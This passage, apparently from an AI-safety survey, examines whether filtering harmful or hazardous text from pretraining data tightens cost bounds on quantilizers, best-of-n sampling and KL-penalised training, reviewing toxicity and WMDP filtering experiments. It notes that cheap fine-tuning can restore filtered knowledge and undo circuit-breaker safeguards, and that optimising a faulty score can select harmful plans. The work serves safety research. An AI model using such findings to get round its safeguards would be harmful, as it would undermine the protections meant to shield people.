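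Calibration is also a weak property. A forecaster who predicts a 30 per cent chance of rain every day is calibrated in any city where it rains on 30 per cent of days, even if they can't tell which days will be wet. A model can likewise get the average rate of harm right but be badly wrong on the few prompts where harm is likely.

### What researchers have measured

Nobody appears to have published a calibration measurement for a model pretrained on harm-filtered text. In the closest experiment, *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of people, places and other entities with placeholders throughout the training text, then compared the resulting models with ordinary ones of the same design. The placeholder models could recall almost no facts unaided. To test calibration, the researchers gave both kinds of model a passage containing the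 relevant information and measured the expected calibration error, the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Training tokens | Ordinary model | Placeholder model |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion | 0.128 | 0.091 |
| 10 billion | 0.115 | 0.083 |
| 20 billion | 0.104 | 0.076 |

The placeholder model trained on 2.5 billion tokens was better calibrated than the ordinary model trained on eight times as many. So removing knowledge before training doesn't have to damage calibration. But these models had at most 3 billion parameters and were further trained on question-answering. They were also given the evidence, whereas a harm-filtered model may have to answer without any.

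*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested its filtered models on common health questions without a supporting passage, and used another language model to grade the answers. After token filtering, correctness fell at least tenfold, while coherence fell only three- or fourfold. Some answers were gibberish, but others were fluent and false, such as a claim that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. The experiment shows that the models confabulate (make up plausible falsehoods), but it didn't measure calibration, because it didn't check whether the models gave these false answers high probability.

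Removing part of a topic may be worse than removing all of it. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) builds on a theorem by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which implies that a well-calibrated model must make up facts at a rate tied to the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training data. If five documents mention a fact and a filter catches four of them, that fact now occurs exactly once. Consistent with this, *HalluHard* (2026) found that language models were more likely to decline questions about invented artworks and research papers than questions about obscure real ones, which they tended to struggle with.

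Knowing nothing about a topic doesn't reliably make a model cautious about it. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), as models learned facts about the individuals in their training data, they also became overconfident about individuals they had never seen. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that commercial models are overconfident on average, and more so on hard tasks. Filtering a topic out of the training data makes questions about it harder, which is a reason to expect overconfidence there. Neither study tested a filtered model.

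The missing experiment looks easy to run. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) has already measured calibration on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark that uses harmless weapons-related knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The model it tested, which the paper doesn't describe as filtered, answered 85.2 per cent of questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.036. When the model was at least 90 per cent confident, it was wrong 3.9 per cent of the time. O'Brien and colleagues have released matching filtered and unfiltered models, so researchers could calculate the calibration of both without training anything. One of the team's tests already compares the probabilities these models give to each possible answer.

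### The price of learning error

Even excellent calibration results wouldn't be enough for a cost bound, which needs a limit on how far the model's distribution is from the target distribution it is supposed to copy. A convenient measure of this distance is total variation, δ, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of actions. If δ is 0.0001, the probability of any set of actions is at most 0.0001 higher under the model than under the target.

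Suppose the target has base cost C and no action costs more than L. In the worst case, the model has moved probability δ from harmless actions to actions that cost L, which adds Lδ to the base cost. The quantilizer can multiply that cost by up to 1/q, so its expected cost is at most

(C + Lδ) / q

In the running example, L = 1,000 and q = 0.01. With δ = 0.0001, the learning error adds 10 to the bound. This raises the bound from 10 to 20 without filtering, and from 1.09 to about 11.1 with it. The filter would tighten the bound ninefold for a perfect copy, but here it lowers the bound by less than half because deleting documents doesn't reduce the Lδ term.

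The worst case requires the model's errors to fall among the highest-scoring plans, which are the only plans a quantilizer samples. If the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a disastrous plan that no human would write, and that plan scores in the top 1%, a 0.01-quantilizer picks it one time in 100.

An error of 0.0001 would be very small for a whole plan. Errors add up over the tokens, so guaranteeing it for a 1,000-token plan would require an average error of about one in ten million per token. Developers can't establish this from the loss figures they track. To do so with Pinsker's inequality, they would have to show that the model's loss on an entire plan is within 0.00000002 nats (the natural-logarithm units they usually use for loss) of the lowest achievable. Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss on human writing to anything like that precision.

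For agents that act in the world, one mistake can also cause others. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) cites an earlier result that if an imitator makes errors at rate ε in situations its human demonstrator would reach, its total error over T steps can grow to T²ε. The first mistake may lead to a situation the demonstrator never reached, where the imitator has learned nothing useful and may go wrong at every remaining step. With one error per million steps and a task of 1,000 steps, T²ε is 1.

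The new bound also depends on L. A comment on Jermyn's post argues that the quantilizer's guarantee disappears if hidden cost has no upper limit, and Jermyn replied that he was sceptical of useful limits. The original bound C/q holds even without such a limit, as long as C is finite and the designer knows it. The new bound, which includes learning error, does not, because an unlimited L makes Lδ unlimited for any δ above zero.

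Cohen, Hutter and Nanda propose an imitator whose guarantee doesn't require L. It considers many possible models of the demonstrator and keeps the plausible ones. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose. In a toy example about recommending restaurants to fussy clients, the imitator asked for help about 490 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs.

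The paper's main theorem shows that events which are sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator. However, the upper bound on an event's probability under the imitator falls only with the logarithm of its probability under the demonstrator, so making a harm ten times rarer in the demonstrations hardly lowers the bound. With the toy example's settings, the bound is above 1 for an event of any realistic probability, so the theorem didn't guarantee the good result observed there. The theorem also assumes that one of the candidate models is exactly right, which is often unrealistic according to the paper.

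Measuring harm in the trained model's own outputs avoids the Lδ term, because the measurement already includes the effect of any learning error. If 300,000 random outputs include no harmful ones, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of harmful outputs is below one in 100,000. The test requires a reliable way to recognise hidden harm, and its result holds only for the mix of prompts used.

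### Best-of-n and KL penalties

Few developers would build an exact quantilizer, but best-of-n sampling is common. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows that, when there are no ties, an output that scores better than a fraction u of the base distribution has a density ratio of exactly n·uⁿ⁻¹, which reaches the cap of n only for the very best outputs. With n = 100, the very best outputs are 100 times as likely as under the base distribution, those at the 99th percentile are about 37 times as likely, and those at the median are almost impossible. About 37 per cent of the outputs that best-of-100 returns come from below the top 1 per cent, which a 0.01-quantilizer never samples. The two methods are almost equally risky for harms that rank at the very top.

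Extra draws soon bring little benefit. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the best of n draws from the base model beats a single draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time. Going from 9 draws to 99 raises that maximum from 90 to 99 per cent but loosens the cost bound elevenfold.

The other common method is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the base model. The KL divergence, K, is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the new model's outputs. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, some faulty score combined with some moderate strength of optimisation does better than no optimisation. The proof doesn't identify the right strength for a given score.

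A KL penalty limits an average, so a rare action can become enormously more likely while K stays small. A limit on how likely follows from an inequality in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), applied here to a single type of harm. For any function h of the output, K is at least the average of h under the new model minus the logarithm of the average of eʰ under the base model. Let the harm have probability p under the base model and s under the new one. Set h to ln(1/p) for harmful outputs and to zero for the others. The average of eʰ is then 1 + (1 − p), which is less than 2, so K ≥ s·ln(1/p) − ln 2. Rearranged, this is

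s ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

To compare the methods, let K be 3.6 nats. This is about the most that best-of-100 can reach, since Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. The table gives the highest probability of harm that each guarantee allows.

| Method | Base rate 1 in 10,000 | Base rate 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 1% | 0.1% |
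| Best of 100 | 1% | 0.1% |
| KL divergence of 3.6 nats | 47% | 37% |

A filter that makes the harm ten times rarer lowers the first two limits tenfold but the KL limit by only about 20 per cent. To halve the KL limit, the filter would have to reduce the base rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million. The KL limit is also fairly tight, because a model that moved 46 per cent of its probability to the one-in-10,000 harm, and scaled everything else down proportionally, would have a KL divergence of just under 3.6 nats.

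Training with a KL penalty makes a harmful output much more likely than it was under the base model only if the faulty score rewards that output strongly enough. Beirami and colleagues give the formula for the ideal result of such training. It multiplies each output's base probability by e^(r/β), where r is the output's score and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the probability of an output scoring 1 rises by a factor of about 485 million relative to that of an output scoring 0. Developers tend to average the KL divergence over many prompts, which could hide a very large shift on a few of them.

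One possible remedy, based on the same formula, is to replace the raw score with the logarithm of u, the output's percentile rank under the base model, and set β to 1/(n − 1). The ideal result is then exactly the best-of-n distribution, which caps the density ratio at n. If training came close enough to that ideal, making a harm ten times rarer in the base model would again make the limit about ten times lower.

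## Experiments that filter toxic text

To measure how much rarer a filter makes a harm, researchers have to train models with and without the filter. They have made this comparison longest for toxic text, such as insults, threats and slurs. The main experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and were the first to measure how a filter changes a base rate of harm. Their filtered models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards.

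### The first tests

*REALTOXICITYPROMPTS* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test that later work relied on. Its prompts are the first halves of 100,000 sentences taken from web pages. A model continues each prompt 25 times, adding up to 20 tokens each time. Perspective API, a commercial classifier trained on online comments, scores every continuation from 0 to 1. The score estimates the probability that the text is toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. The main result is the share of prompts that produce at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more.

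In the worst case for best-of-25 sampling, a faulty utility function ranks toxic outputs above all others, so the sampler returns a toxic output whenever any of the 25 draws is toxic. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic output in 25 draws on 48 per cent of harmless prompts and 88 per cent of toxic ones. The rate for a single draw can be far lower. If every harmless prompt were equally risky, a toxic rate of 2.6 per cent per draw would be enough to produce the 48 per cent.

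Having a model imitate a cleaner source didn't help much. CTRL, a model that takes a code for the kind of text to imitate, still produced toxic text on 44 per cent of harmless prompts when given the code for Wikipedia.

In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) wrote a few hateful or inflammatory sentences, appended each one to the opening of every training document, and used a language model to calculate how likely it was as a continuation. They removed a document if any of the sentences was too likely, which cut the dataset by 3.7 per cent.

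Human evaluators judged 9.43 per cent of the documents marked for removal to be harmful, compared with 0.66 per cent of those marked to keep. The condition for a tighter bound therefore held easily at the level of documents, even though 83 per cent of the documents marked for removal were harmless. If the same proportions apply to the 3.7 per cent finally removed, the filter removed only about a third of the harmful documents. In models with 355 million parameters, the maximum toxicity score was 0.93 without filtering and 0.78 with it. Further training of an existing model on the filtered text gave a score of 0.80, so most of the benefit didn't require training from scratch.

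Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, filtered much more strictly. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages, after removing every document that Perspective scored above a threshold. They also tried filtering the outputs of a model trained on the unfiltered text. This model writes up to four continuations and returns the first that a separate classifier rates as safe, or the least toxic if none passes. The last three columns give the share of cases in which at least one of 25 outputs was toxic.

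| Method | C4 kept | No prompt | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Training filter, 0.2 | 85% | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| Training filter, 0.1 | 57% | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| Training filter, 0.05 | 22% | 4% | 17% | 41% |
| Output filter only | 100% | 1% | 5% | 31% |

Only about 0.6 per cent of C4 documents have a Perspective toxicity score of 0.5 or more, and even the mildest filter removed all of them. The filtered models still produced plenty of text that Perspective rated toxic, whereas an ideal filter that deleted toxic actions would have brought the rates of such text close to zero. This fits the earlier point that deleting documents is not the same as deleting actions.

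Filtering the outputs comes closer to the ideal filter, and it did better than every training filter in the table. Deleting training documents is an indirect way to lower C when a classifier can recognise the harm in finished text. The two methods worked better together than either did alone. Adding the output filter to the model trained on the most heavily filtered data brought the rate down to 1 per cent on harmless prompts and 8 per cent on toxic ones.

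### Harmless text that the filters removed

A toxicity filter's false positives are spread unevenly across demographic groups. Welbl and colleagues found that their unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors equally well, while the filtered models did worse on sentences about women. Filtering also hurt predictions of text about Hispanic Americans more than text about European Americans, and of tweets in African-American English more than tweets in what the researchers call White-Aligned English.

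Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern with methods that change a finished model or steer its output instead of filtering pretraining data. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less accurately. One method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-Aligned English, but by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. Another method, at its strongest setting, raised the ratio of perplexity on African-American English to perplexity on White-Aligned English from about 3 to almost 400.

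Xu and colleagues blame the classifiers' training data. Toxic comments often target minorities, and annotators who don't know a dialect may mistake it for abuse, so a classifier learns to treat words for minority groups and the dialect as signs of toxicity.

For a quantilizer, the share of good actions that a filter removes can therefore depend on who is asking as well as on the task. A toxicity filter could tighten the bound for most questions but loosen it for a question about gay history.

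Average loss may not reveal that a filter rejects all text about a particular group. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts at least a fraction ε of what the model writes, the loss per token rises by at most −ln ε divided by the document's length in tokens. A filter that rejected half of all 1,000-token documents, including every one about women, would therefore raise the loss by less than 0.001 per token.

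Newer filters try to separate text about harm from harmful text. The classifier in *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) sorts web pages into safe, topical and toxic, where a topical page discusses a harm without promoting it. Even so, most of its false positives were pages that reported on something harmful.

### The largest comparison of filters

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran the most extensive experiments in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, sources or filtering of the training text. Their toxicity filters removed documents that Perspective scored above a threshold of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. They also tried a list of banned words and an "inverse" filter that removed the least toxic documents, those scoring below 0.06.

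They then tested two abilities. For toxic generation, they used the prompts from Gehman and colleagues, with 25 outputs per prompt, plus a set of identity prompts, which mention gender, race or religion. For toxicity identification, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples and measured how well it separated toxic from harmless text in four tests. In the table of C4 results, the columns for harmless and toxic prompts again give the chance of at least one toxic output in 25, but the identity column gives the toxic share of all outputs.

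| Filter | C4 kept | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts | Identity prompts | Identification | Question-answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse, 0.06 | 92% | 49.6% | 87.8% | 4.8% | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| None | 100% | 41.8% | 84.6% | 3.9% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 98% | 41.9% | 84.3% | 3.9% | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 40.3% | 81.1% | 3.1% | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| 0.7 | 86% | 34.8% | 71.3% | 2.4% | −1.6 | −1.2 |
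| 0.5 | 76% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| 0.3 | 61% | 19.8% | 55.0% | 1.2% | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Banned words | 79% | 31.8% | 74.7% | 2.3% | −1.8 | not given |

Heavier filtering made models generate less toxic text but also made them worse at identifying it. At a threshold of 0.3, toxic outputs on identity prompts fell by more than two-thirds, while the average question-answering score fell by 2.7 points. Identification scores fell by 5.2 per cent on average. The largest drops were on the two of the four tests that came from DynaHate, a collection of examples designed to be hard for classifiers, where scores fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6. Scores on the other two fell by less than 2 points.

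Among the toxicity filters, the inverse filter, which removes the least toxic text, produced the model that generated the most toxic text but also identified toxicity best on all four tests. Longpre and colleagues therefore advise developers who want a model to detect toxicity to use this filter instead of removing the most toxic text.

The same threshold of 0.3 worked less well on the Pile, a dataset of web pages, books, code and academic papers. It again removed about 40 per cent of the documents, but the rate of toxic outputs fell only from 4.6 to 2.2 per cent on identity prompts and from 44.4 to 31.4 per cent on harmless prompts.

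Toxicity thresholds aren't comparable between studies. Welbl and colleagues removed 15 per cent of C4 with a cut-off of 0.2, while Longpre and colleagues removed 39 per cent with a cut-off of 0.3, which should be milder. This is probably partly because Longpre and colleagues used a version of C4 without its usual banned-words filter, so it started with more toxic text.

### When other kinds of selection raise toxicity

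Longpre and colleagues also tested quality filters, which keep text that resembles Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Nearly every developer uses such filters. They improved question-answering on average, but toxic generation rose by 7 to 11 per cent.

One reason may be that high-quality text can still contain profanity and sexual content. The books in the Pile scored high on quality but had more of both than the average source. A filter that favours text that resembles books could therefore delete material that is less toxic than average, which would raise the base cost in the formula for C′.

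In the same paper, removing Wikipedia (about 2 per cent of the Pile) raised toxic generation by 4.2 per cent, and removing books lowered it by 6.2 per cent.

The size of the increase from quality filtering is doubtful, though. Longpre and colleagues give two sets of scores for unfiltered C4, and the toxic rate on identity prompts is 3.4 per cent in one and 3.9 in the other. They use the set with the lower rate as the baseline for the quality filters. Using the other set shrinks the overall increase to between 3 and 6 per cent. Removing the highest-quality text also raised toxic generation, which is hard to explain unless mid-quality text is the most toxic or the baseline was unusually low. These figures don't show that a quality filter raises C by much, though a developer can't assume that it leaves C unchanged.

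### What else could explain the results

Those two sets of scores also give a rough idea of the noise, since they differ by 1.9 points on one identification test for what should be the same unfiltered dataset. The drops of 0.7 and 0.9 per cent under the mildest toxicity filters could therefore be chance. The drop at 0.3 is harder to attribute to chance, particularly since the Pile models also got steadily worse at identification as filtering increased.

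Filtering also leaves less text. Longpre and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps, so the filtered models trained for just as long on fewer distinct documents. They concede that this could explain the drop in question-answering. A control model trained on text with the same share of documents removed at random would have shown whether it does, but they didn't include one. The quality filters offer some indirect evidence that what a filter removes matters as well as how much. The strictest kept only 46 per cent of C4, and question-answering still improved by 0.7 points.

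The loss of text may matter more for larger training runs. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* predicts that with enough computing power, no existing filter is likely to improve on training on unfiltered web text.

The identification tests measure how well each model could recognise toxicity after training on labelled toxic examples for 10,000 steps. A designer who wants γ itself to steer away from harm needs to know how well the pretrained model recognises toxicity without that training, which these tests don't measure. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models might be wider in that case. But the gap at 0.3 remained even after a large amount of relevant training, which suggests that late fine-tuning can't fully replace what the filter removed.

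The most awkward problem is that Perspective both filtered the training text and scored the outputs. Abuse that it fails to detect stays in the training text and isn't counted in the outputs. A model could therefore produce less of the toxicity that Perspective detects and no less of the rest. Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with their own judgements and found a correlation of 0.83 for web documents, but only 0.65 for text generated by GPT-2.

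Ngo and colleagues used a different filter that removed mostly text Perspective did not flag, yet the resulting model's Perspective toxicity scores still fell. Welbl and colleagues had people rate the outputs for toxicity, and those ratings fell too.

Perspective also made errors in the opposite direction. According to the human ratings, most of the outputs it rated as very likely toxic after heavy filtering were false alarms. Among the outputs of the most heavily filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2 per cent contained the word "gay". Perspective may therefore understate how much a strong filter reduces the toxicity it can detect. Together, the studies leave little doubt that filtering lowers toxic generation, but the size of the reduction remains uncertain.

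### Later and larger experiments

No later study appears to have tested this range of thresholds at close to the scale of current models. Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly address other questions. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), for example, confirms that adding toxic text makes a pretrained model more toxic, but finds that the model becomes less toxic once researchers steer it away from toxicity.

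In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web text from 0 to 5 for harm. They trained one model with 1.7 billion parameters only on text rated 0 and another of the same size on all the text. All the models in the study then went through safety training, followed by ordinary fine-tuning on maths problems. Afterwards, the model trained only on text rated 0 complied with 43.8 per cent of harmful requests, and the model trained on everything complied with 38.8 per cent. Rewriting the harmful text in an educational style and adding examples of refusals worked much better than deleting it. Adding lessons on ethics as well lowered the rate to 20.0 per cent.

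This is consistent with the older results, because complying with a harmful request after two rounds of further training is a different behaviour from producing insults straight after pretraining. A lower rate of toxic output in the base model therefore can't be used as a measure of how safely the finished model behaves.

Minder and colleagues trained a larger filtered model, with 3 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens of text. Their control is also better than those in the older studies. The harmful documents stayed in the input with their training signal switched off, so the filtered and unfiltered models received the same text in the same order. The evaluations covered moral choices, resistance to attacks and general ability, but not toxic generation. Both models' choices in moral dilemmas implied a ranking with learning and creativity first, while the choices of models trained on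 added moral commentary from the start favoured truthfulness and justice. Filtering doesn't seem to have changed the model's priorities much.

*No Safe Dose* (2026) is the closest thing to a modern dose-response experiment, though it tested image generators rather than text models. It varied the share of unsafe images in the training data of several models, including ones with 1.2 and 3.6 billion parameters. More unsafe training images led to more unsafe outputs, but removing all of them didn't bring the rate to zero. With a safer text encoder, the component that interprets the prompt, 9.6 per cent of outputs were still unsafe. Filtering caused no consistent loss of image quality. However, fine-tuning on attractive pictures that all four of the study's judges rated safe raised the unsafe rate again, possibly because the models became more capable and realistic. A designer who measures C before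 such fine-tuning would need to measure it again afterwards.

### What the figures imply for C

Suppose a toxic output has a cost of 1 and any other output has a cost of 0. Then C is the toxic rate for a single draw, which the identity prompts measure directly. On C4, the strictest filter used by Longpre and colleagues cut this rate from 3.9 to 1.2 per cent, a factor of about 3.3. At the extremes of the confidence intervals, the factor could be as low as about two or as high as about five.

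The filter would then lower the cost bound of a quantilizer with q = 0.1 from 0.39 to 0.12. The designer could instead keep the bound at 0.39 and lower q to about 0.03. With q = 0.01, the filter would lower the bound from 3.9 to 1.2, but a bound above 1 guarantees nothing because no output can cost more than 1. Judged on this measure alone, even the heaviest filter in these experiments leaves toxic text far too common for hard optimisation to be safe.

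The filter's side effects on ordinary tasks look small by comparison. Question-answering performance fell by 2.7 points, while toxic generation fell by more than half. If question-answering performance indicates how many useful actions survive, the filter removed a much larger share of the cost than of the useful actions, as the bound at a fixed standard requires. Nobody directly measured the share of useful actions removed.

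These estimates apply to the model when its less likely tokens are excluded. Longpre and colleagues sampled each token from the 40 most likely, and Welbl and colleagues from the most likely tokens that together had 90 per cent of the probability. Both methods are common ways to avoid gibberish, but they also exclude rare outputs. Nobody has measured C for the full distribution, which a designer would need to bound the cost of quantilizing it.

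### Why toxicity is a weak stand-in for catastrophe

An average like C can depend almost entirely on very rare events, and toxicity scores provide little information about those. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each toxic output costs 1 and that one output in a million is a catastrophe costing 1 million. With a toxic rate of 3.9 per cent, C is 1.039, and the catastrophe accounts for over 96 per cent of it. Lowering the toxic rate to 1.2 per cent would lower C only to 1.012. If the filter also acted like an ideal one that deleted 39 per cent of all actions but not the catastrophe, the catastrophe would become 1.64 times as likely and C would rise to about 1.65.

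Toxicity scores also can't show which outputs are the worst. Welbl and colleagues point out that a text with a Perspective score of 0.7 is more likely to be toxic, according to the classifier, than one scoring 0.5, but it isn't necessarily more harmful. An obvious swear word can outscore a carefully worded threat. The cost bound depends on the severity of each action as well as its probability, and no threshold on this scale measures severity.

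The tests also cover only twenty tokens of text, which is enough for an insult but too short for a plan to defraud a company. The harm in such a plan may also depend on what happens when somebody carries it out.

Experiments on toxicity may understate how well filtering works against dangerous knowledge. According to O'Brien and colleagues, filtering seems to give lasting protection against dangerous scientific knowledge but not against toxicity or attempts to comply with harmful requests. They speculate that this is because only the first depends on precise knowledge. A model can put together an insult from ordinary English once a few examples in the prompt show it the tone, but learning a tone doesn't let it work out the steps for growing a dangerous virus.

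## Experiments that filter hazardous knowledge

Since 2025, several groups have trained models with and without text on dangerous science. They measured what the models knew and how easily the models could later learn the missing material. None measured how often a model takes a harmful action.

### Two experiments with weapons-related text

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens in two phases. The first phase used 500 billion tokens of general web text, and the second used 50 billion tokens richer in science and instructions. One model trained on unfiltered data. For another, a strong filter deleted every document that the keyword list flagged, including 8.42 per cent of documents in the first phase. A weaker filter did the same in the first phase but let the classifier restore harmless documents in the second. The filtered models repeated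 a small part of their data so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

The filters took little compute but were imprecise. Even using the classifier in both phases would have added only 0.83 per cent to training compute. On a labelled test set, the keyword list caught 98 per cent of the documents the researchers wanted to remove, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. The classifier's threshold was also very strict, rejecting any document that scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1.

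The main test was the biology part of WMDP, which has 1,273 four-option questions. The unfiltered model answered 52.8 per cent correctly and the strongly filtered one 39.9 per cent. Filtering did not visibly damage unrelated abilities. The average across four general benchmarks was 56.1 per cent without filtering, 55.5 with the strong filter and 57.9 with the weaker one. The strong filter's largest loss was 1.7 points, on a broad exam whose 57 subjects include biology.

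Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a similar experiment at the AI company Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They compared six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons so that they could remove it. The method that used the least compute matched documents against a list of names. The methods that used the most relied on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading Anthropic model, for instance by asking it to judge each document. They also trained a much smaller language model on labelled examples.

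Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to compare these methods on, so they created some by asking Sonnet to answer harmful and harmless exam questions. Sonnet was best at sorting the documents into harmful and harmless, with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score with a maximum of 1). The small trained model scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training corpus, so the small model did the main filtering, and the researchers tried adding Sonnet as a second step.

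That second step made the filter useless. The model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on weapons questions than the model trained on unfiltered data, so the classifier's accuracy on labelled examples was a poor guide to the filter's effect on a model. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones in their test.

The small classifier worked better alone. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with no significant loss on tests of prose, code, maths, general knowledge and ordinary science. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool, so both models trained on the same number of examples. The drop therefore can't be explained by a smaller training set, which complicates the toxicity results of Longpre and colleagues.

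### What a quiz score measures

Chen and colleagues describe their result as a 33 per cent reduction relative to chance. Random guessing among four options scores 25 per cent on average. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above that and the filtered model 5.8 points above it, which is a third less. At the extremes of the stated error ranges, the reduction could be as small as 25 per cent or as large as 41 per cent.

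If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. By this formula, filtering cut the share of known answers from 11.6 to 7.7 per cent.

But models don't guess at random when they don't know the answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option on the biology questions scores 46 per cent, higher than their strongly filtered model. Three other language models scored between 50 and 55 per cent when they saw the options without the question.

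The researchers therefore made two harder versions of the test. One leaves out the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly from the options alone. The other is an answer-completion test, which doesn't show the model the options. It checks which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, after adjusting for length. The last column below shows the strong filter's results after the same correction for chance.

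| Version of the test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weaker filter | Reduction above chance, strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% | 46% |
| Without guessable questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% | 47% |
| Answer completion | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 100% |

So the same filter removed about half of the model's measured knowledge or all of it, depending on the form of the question. Unfamiliarity with exams doesn't seem to explain the gap, because extra training on unrelated multiple-choice questions raised the scores of both the unfiltered model and the one with the weaker filter by only about two points.

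A score at chance also doesn't prove that the model knows nothing. The answer-completion test has 1,076 questions, so with sampling error alone, a model that scores 24.4 per cent could know nearly 3 per cent of the answers. That is small for most purposes, but may not be for a quantilizer with a small q.

A designer can learn little about γ even from a correct answer on this test. The model answers correctly if it assigns the right answer a higher probability than each of three wrong ones, even if all four are extremely improbable. For example, the right answer could have a probability of one in a million and the wrong ones one in ten million each, but the model would almost never write it unprompted.

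Even without filtering, these models also scored lower on the biology questions than current models do. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs only until the unfiltered version passed 50 per cent. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of 78 to 86 per cent for four openly available models on the same part of WMDP.

### Teaching the knowledge back

When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can train the model further. To test resistance to this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the kind of text the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best existing post-training safeguards.

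One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that harmful text disrupts its internal processing. It matched or beat filtering on some tests of untampered models. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, not selected for biology, quickly undid it. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology.

The Wikipedia result may matter more than the hostile one to a quantilizer's designer, who may well fine-tune the model for a job after measuring C but won't attack it. In the image experiments in *No Safe Dose*, harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of unsafe outputs again. Missing technical knowledge seems less likely to return this way, since ordinary text doesn't contain it.

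Filtering gives only modest protection against a determined attacker. The hostile fine-tuning used about 0.06 per cent as many tokens as the original training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the filter costs under $100 in computing time if the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a large amount of fine-tuning. They expect suitable text to be harder to get than computing time, and note that the WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000 to make.

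Where the missing data is public, that obstacle largely disappears. Maiwald and colleagues studied models that predict the building blocks of proteins much as a language model predicts words. They removed viral proteins from the training data, then fine-tuned the trained models on those proteins. The fine-tuning restored almost all of the lost performance and cost at most about $80, even for their largest model.

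O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false statements about dangerous biology to the training text. This didn't help, and on several tests the models showed more knowledge of dangerous biology than models trained with filtering alone. The researchers suspect that training on text that sounded like biology made the models better at exploiting weaknesses in the quiz.

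### Removing tokens instead of documents

The medical experiments in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* compared filtering whole documents with filtering single tokens, and treated biology as the closely related subject to keep.

To filter individual tokens, the researchers first labelled them using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which match a recognisable topic. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then also marked neighbouring tokens that showed a weaker response. They trained a small classifier on these labels, which could then label the whole corpus with little compute.

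The experiments filtered medical tokens in two ways, loss masking and removal. Loss masking leaves a token in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Removal is more thorough, but it leaves gaps in the surrounding text.

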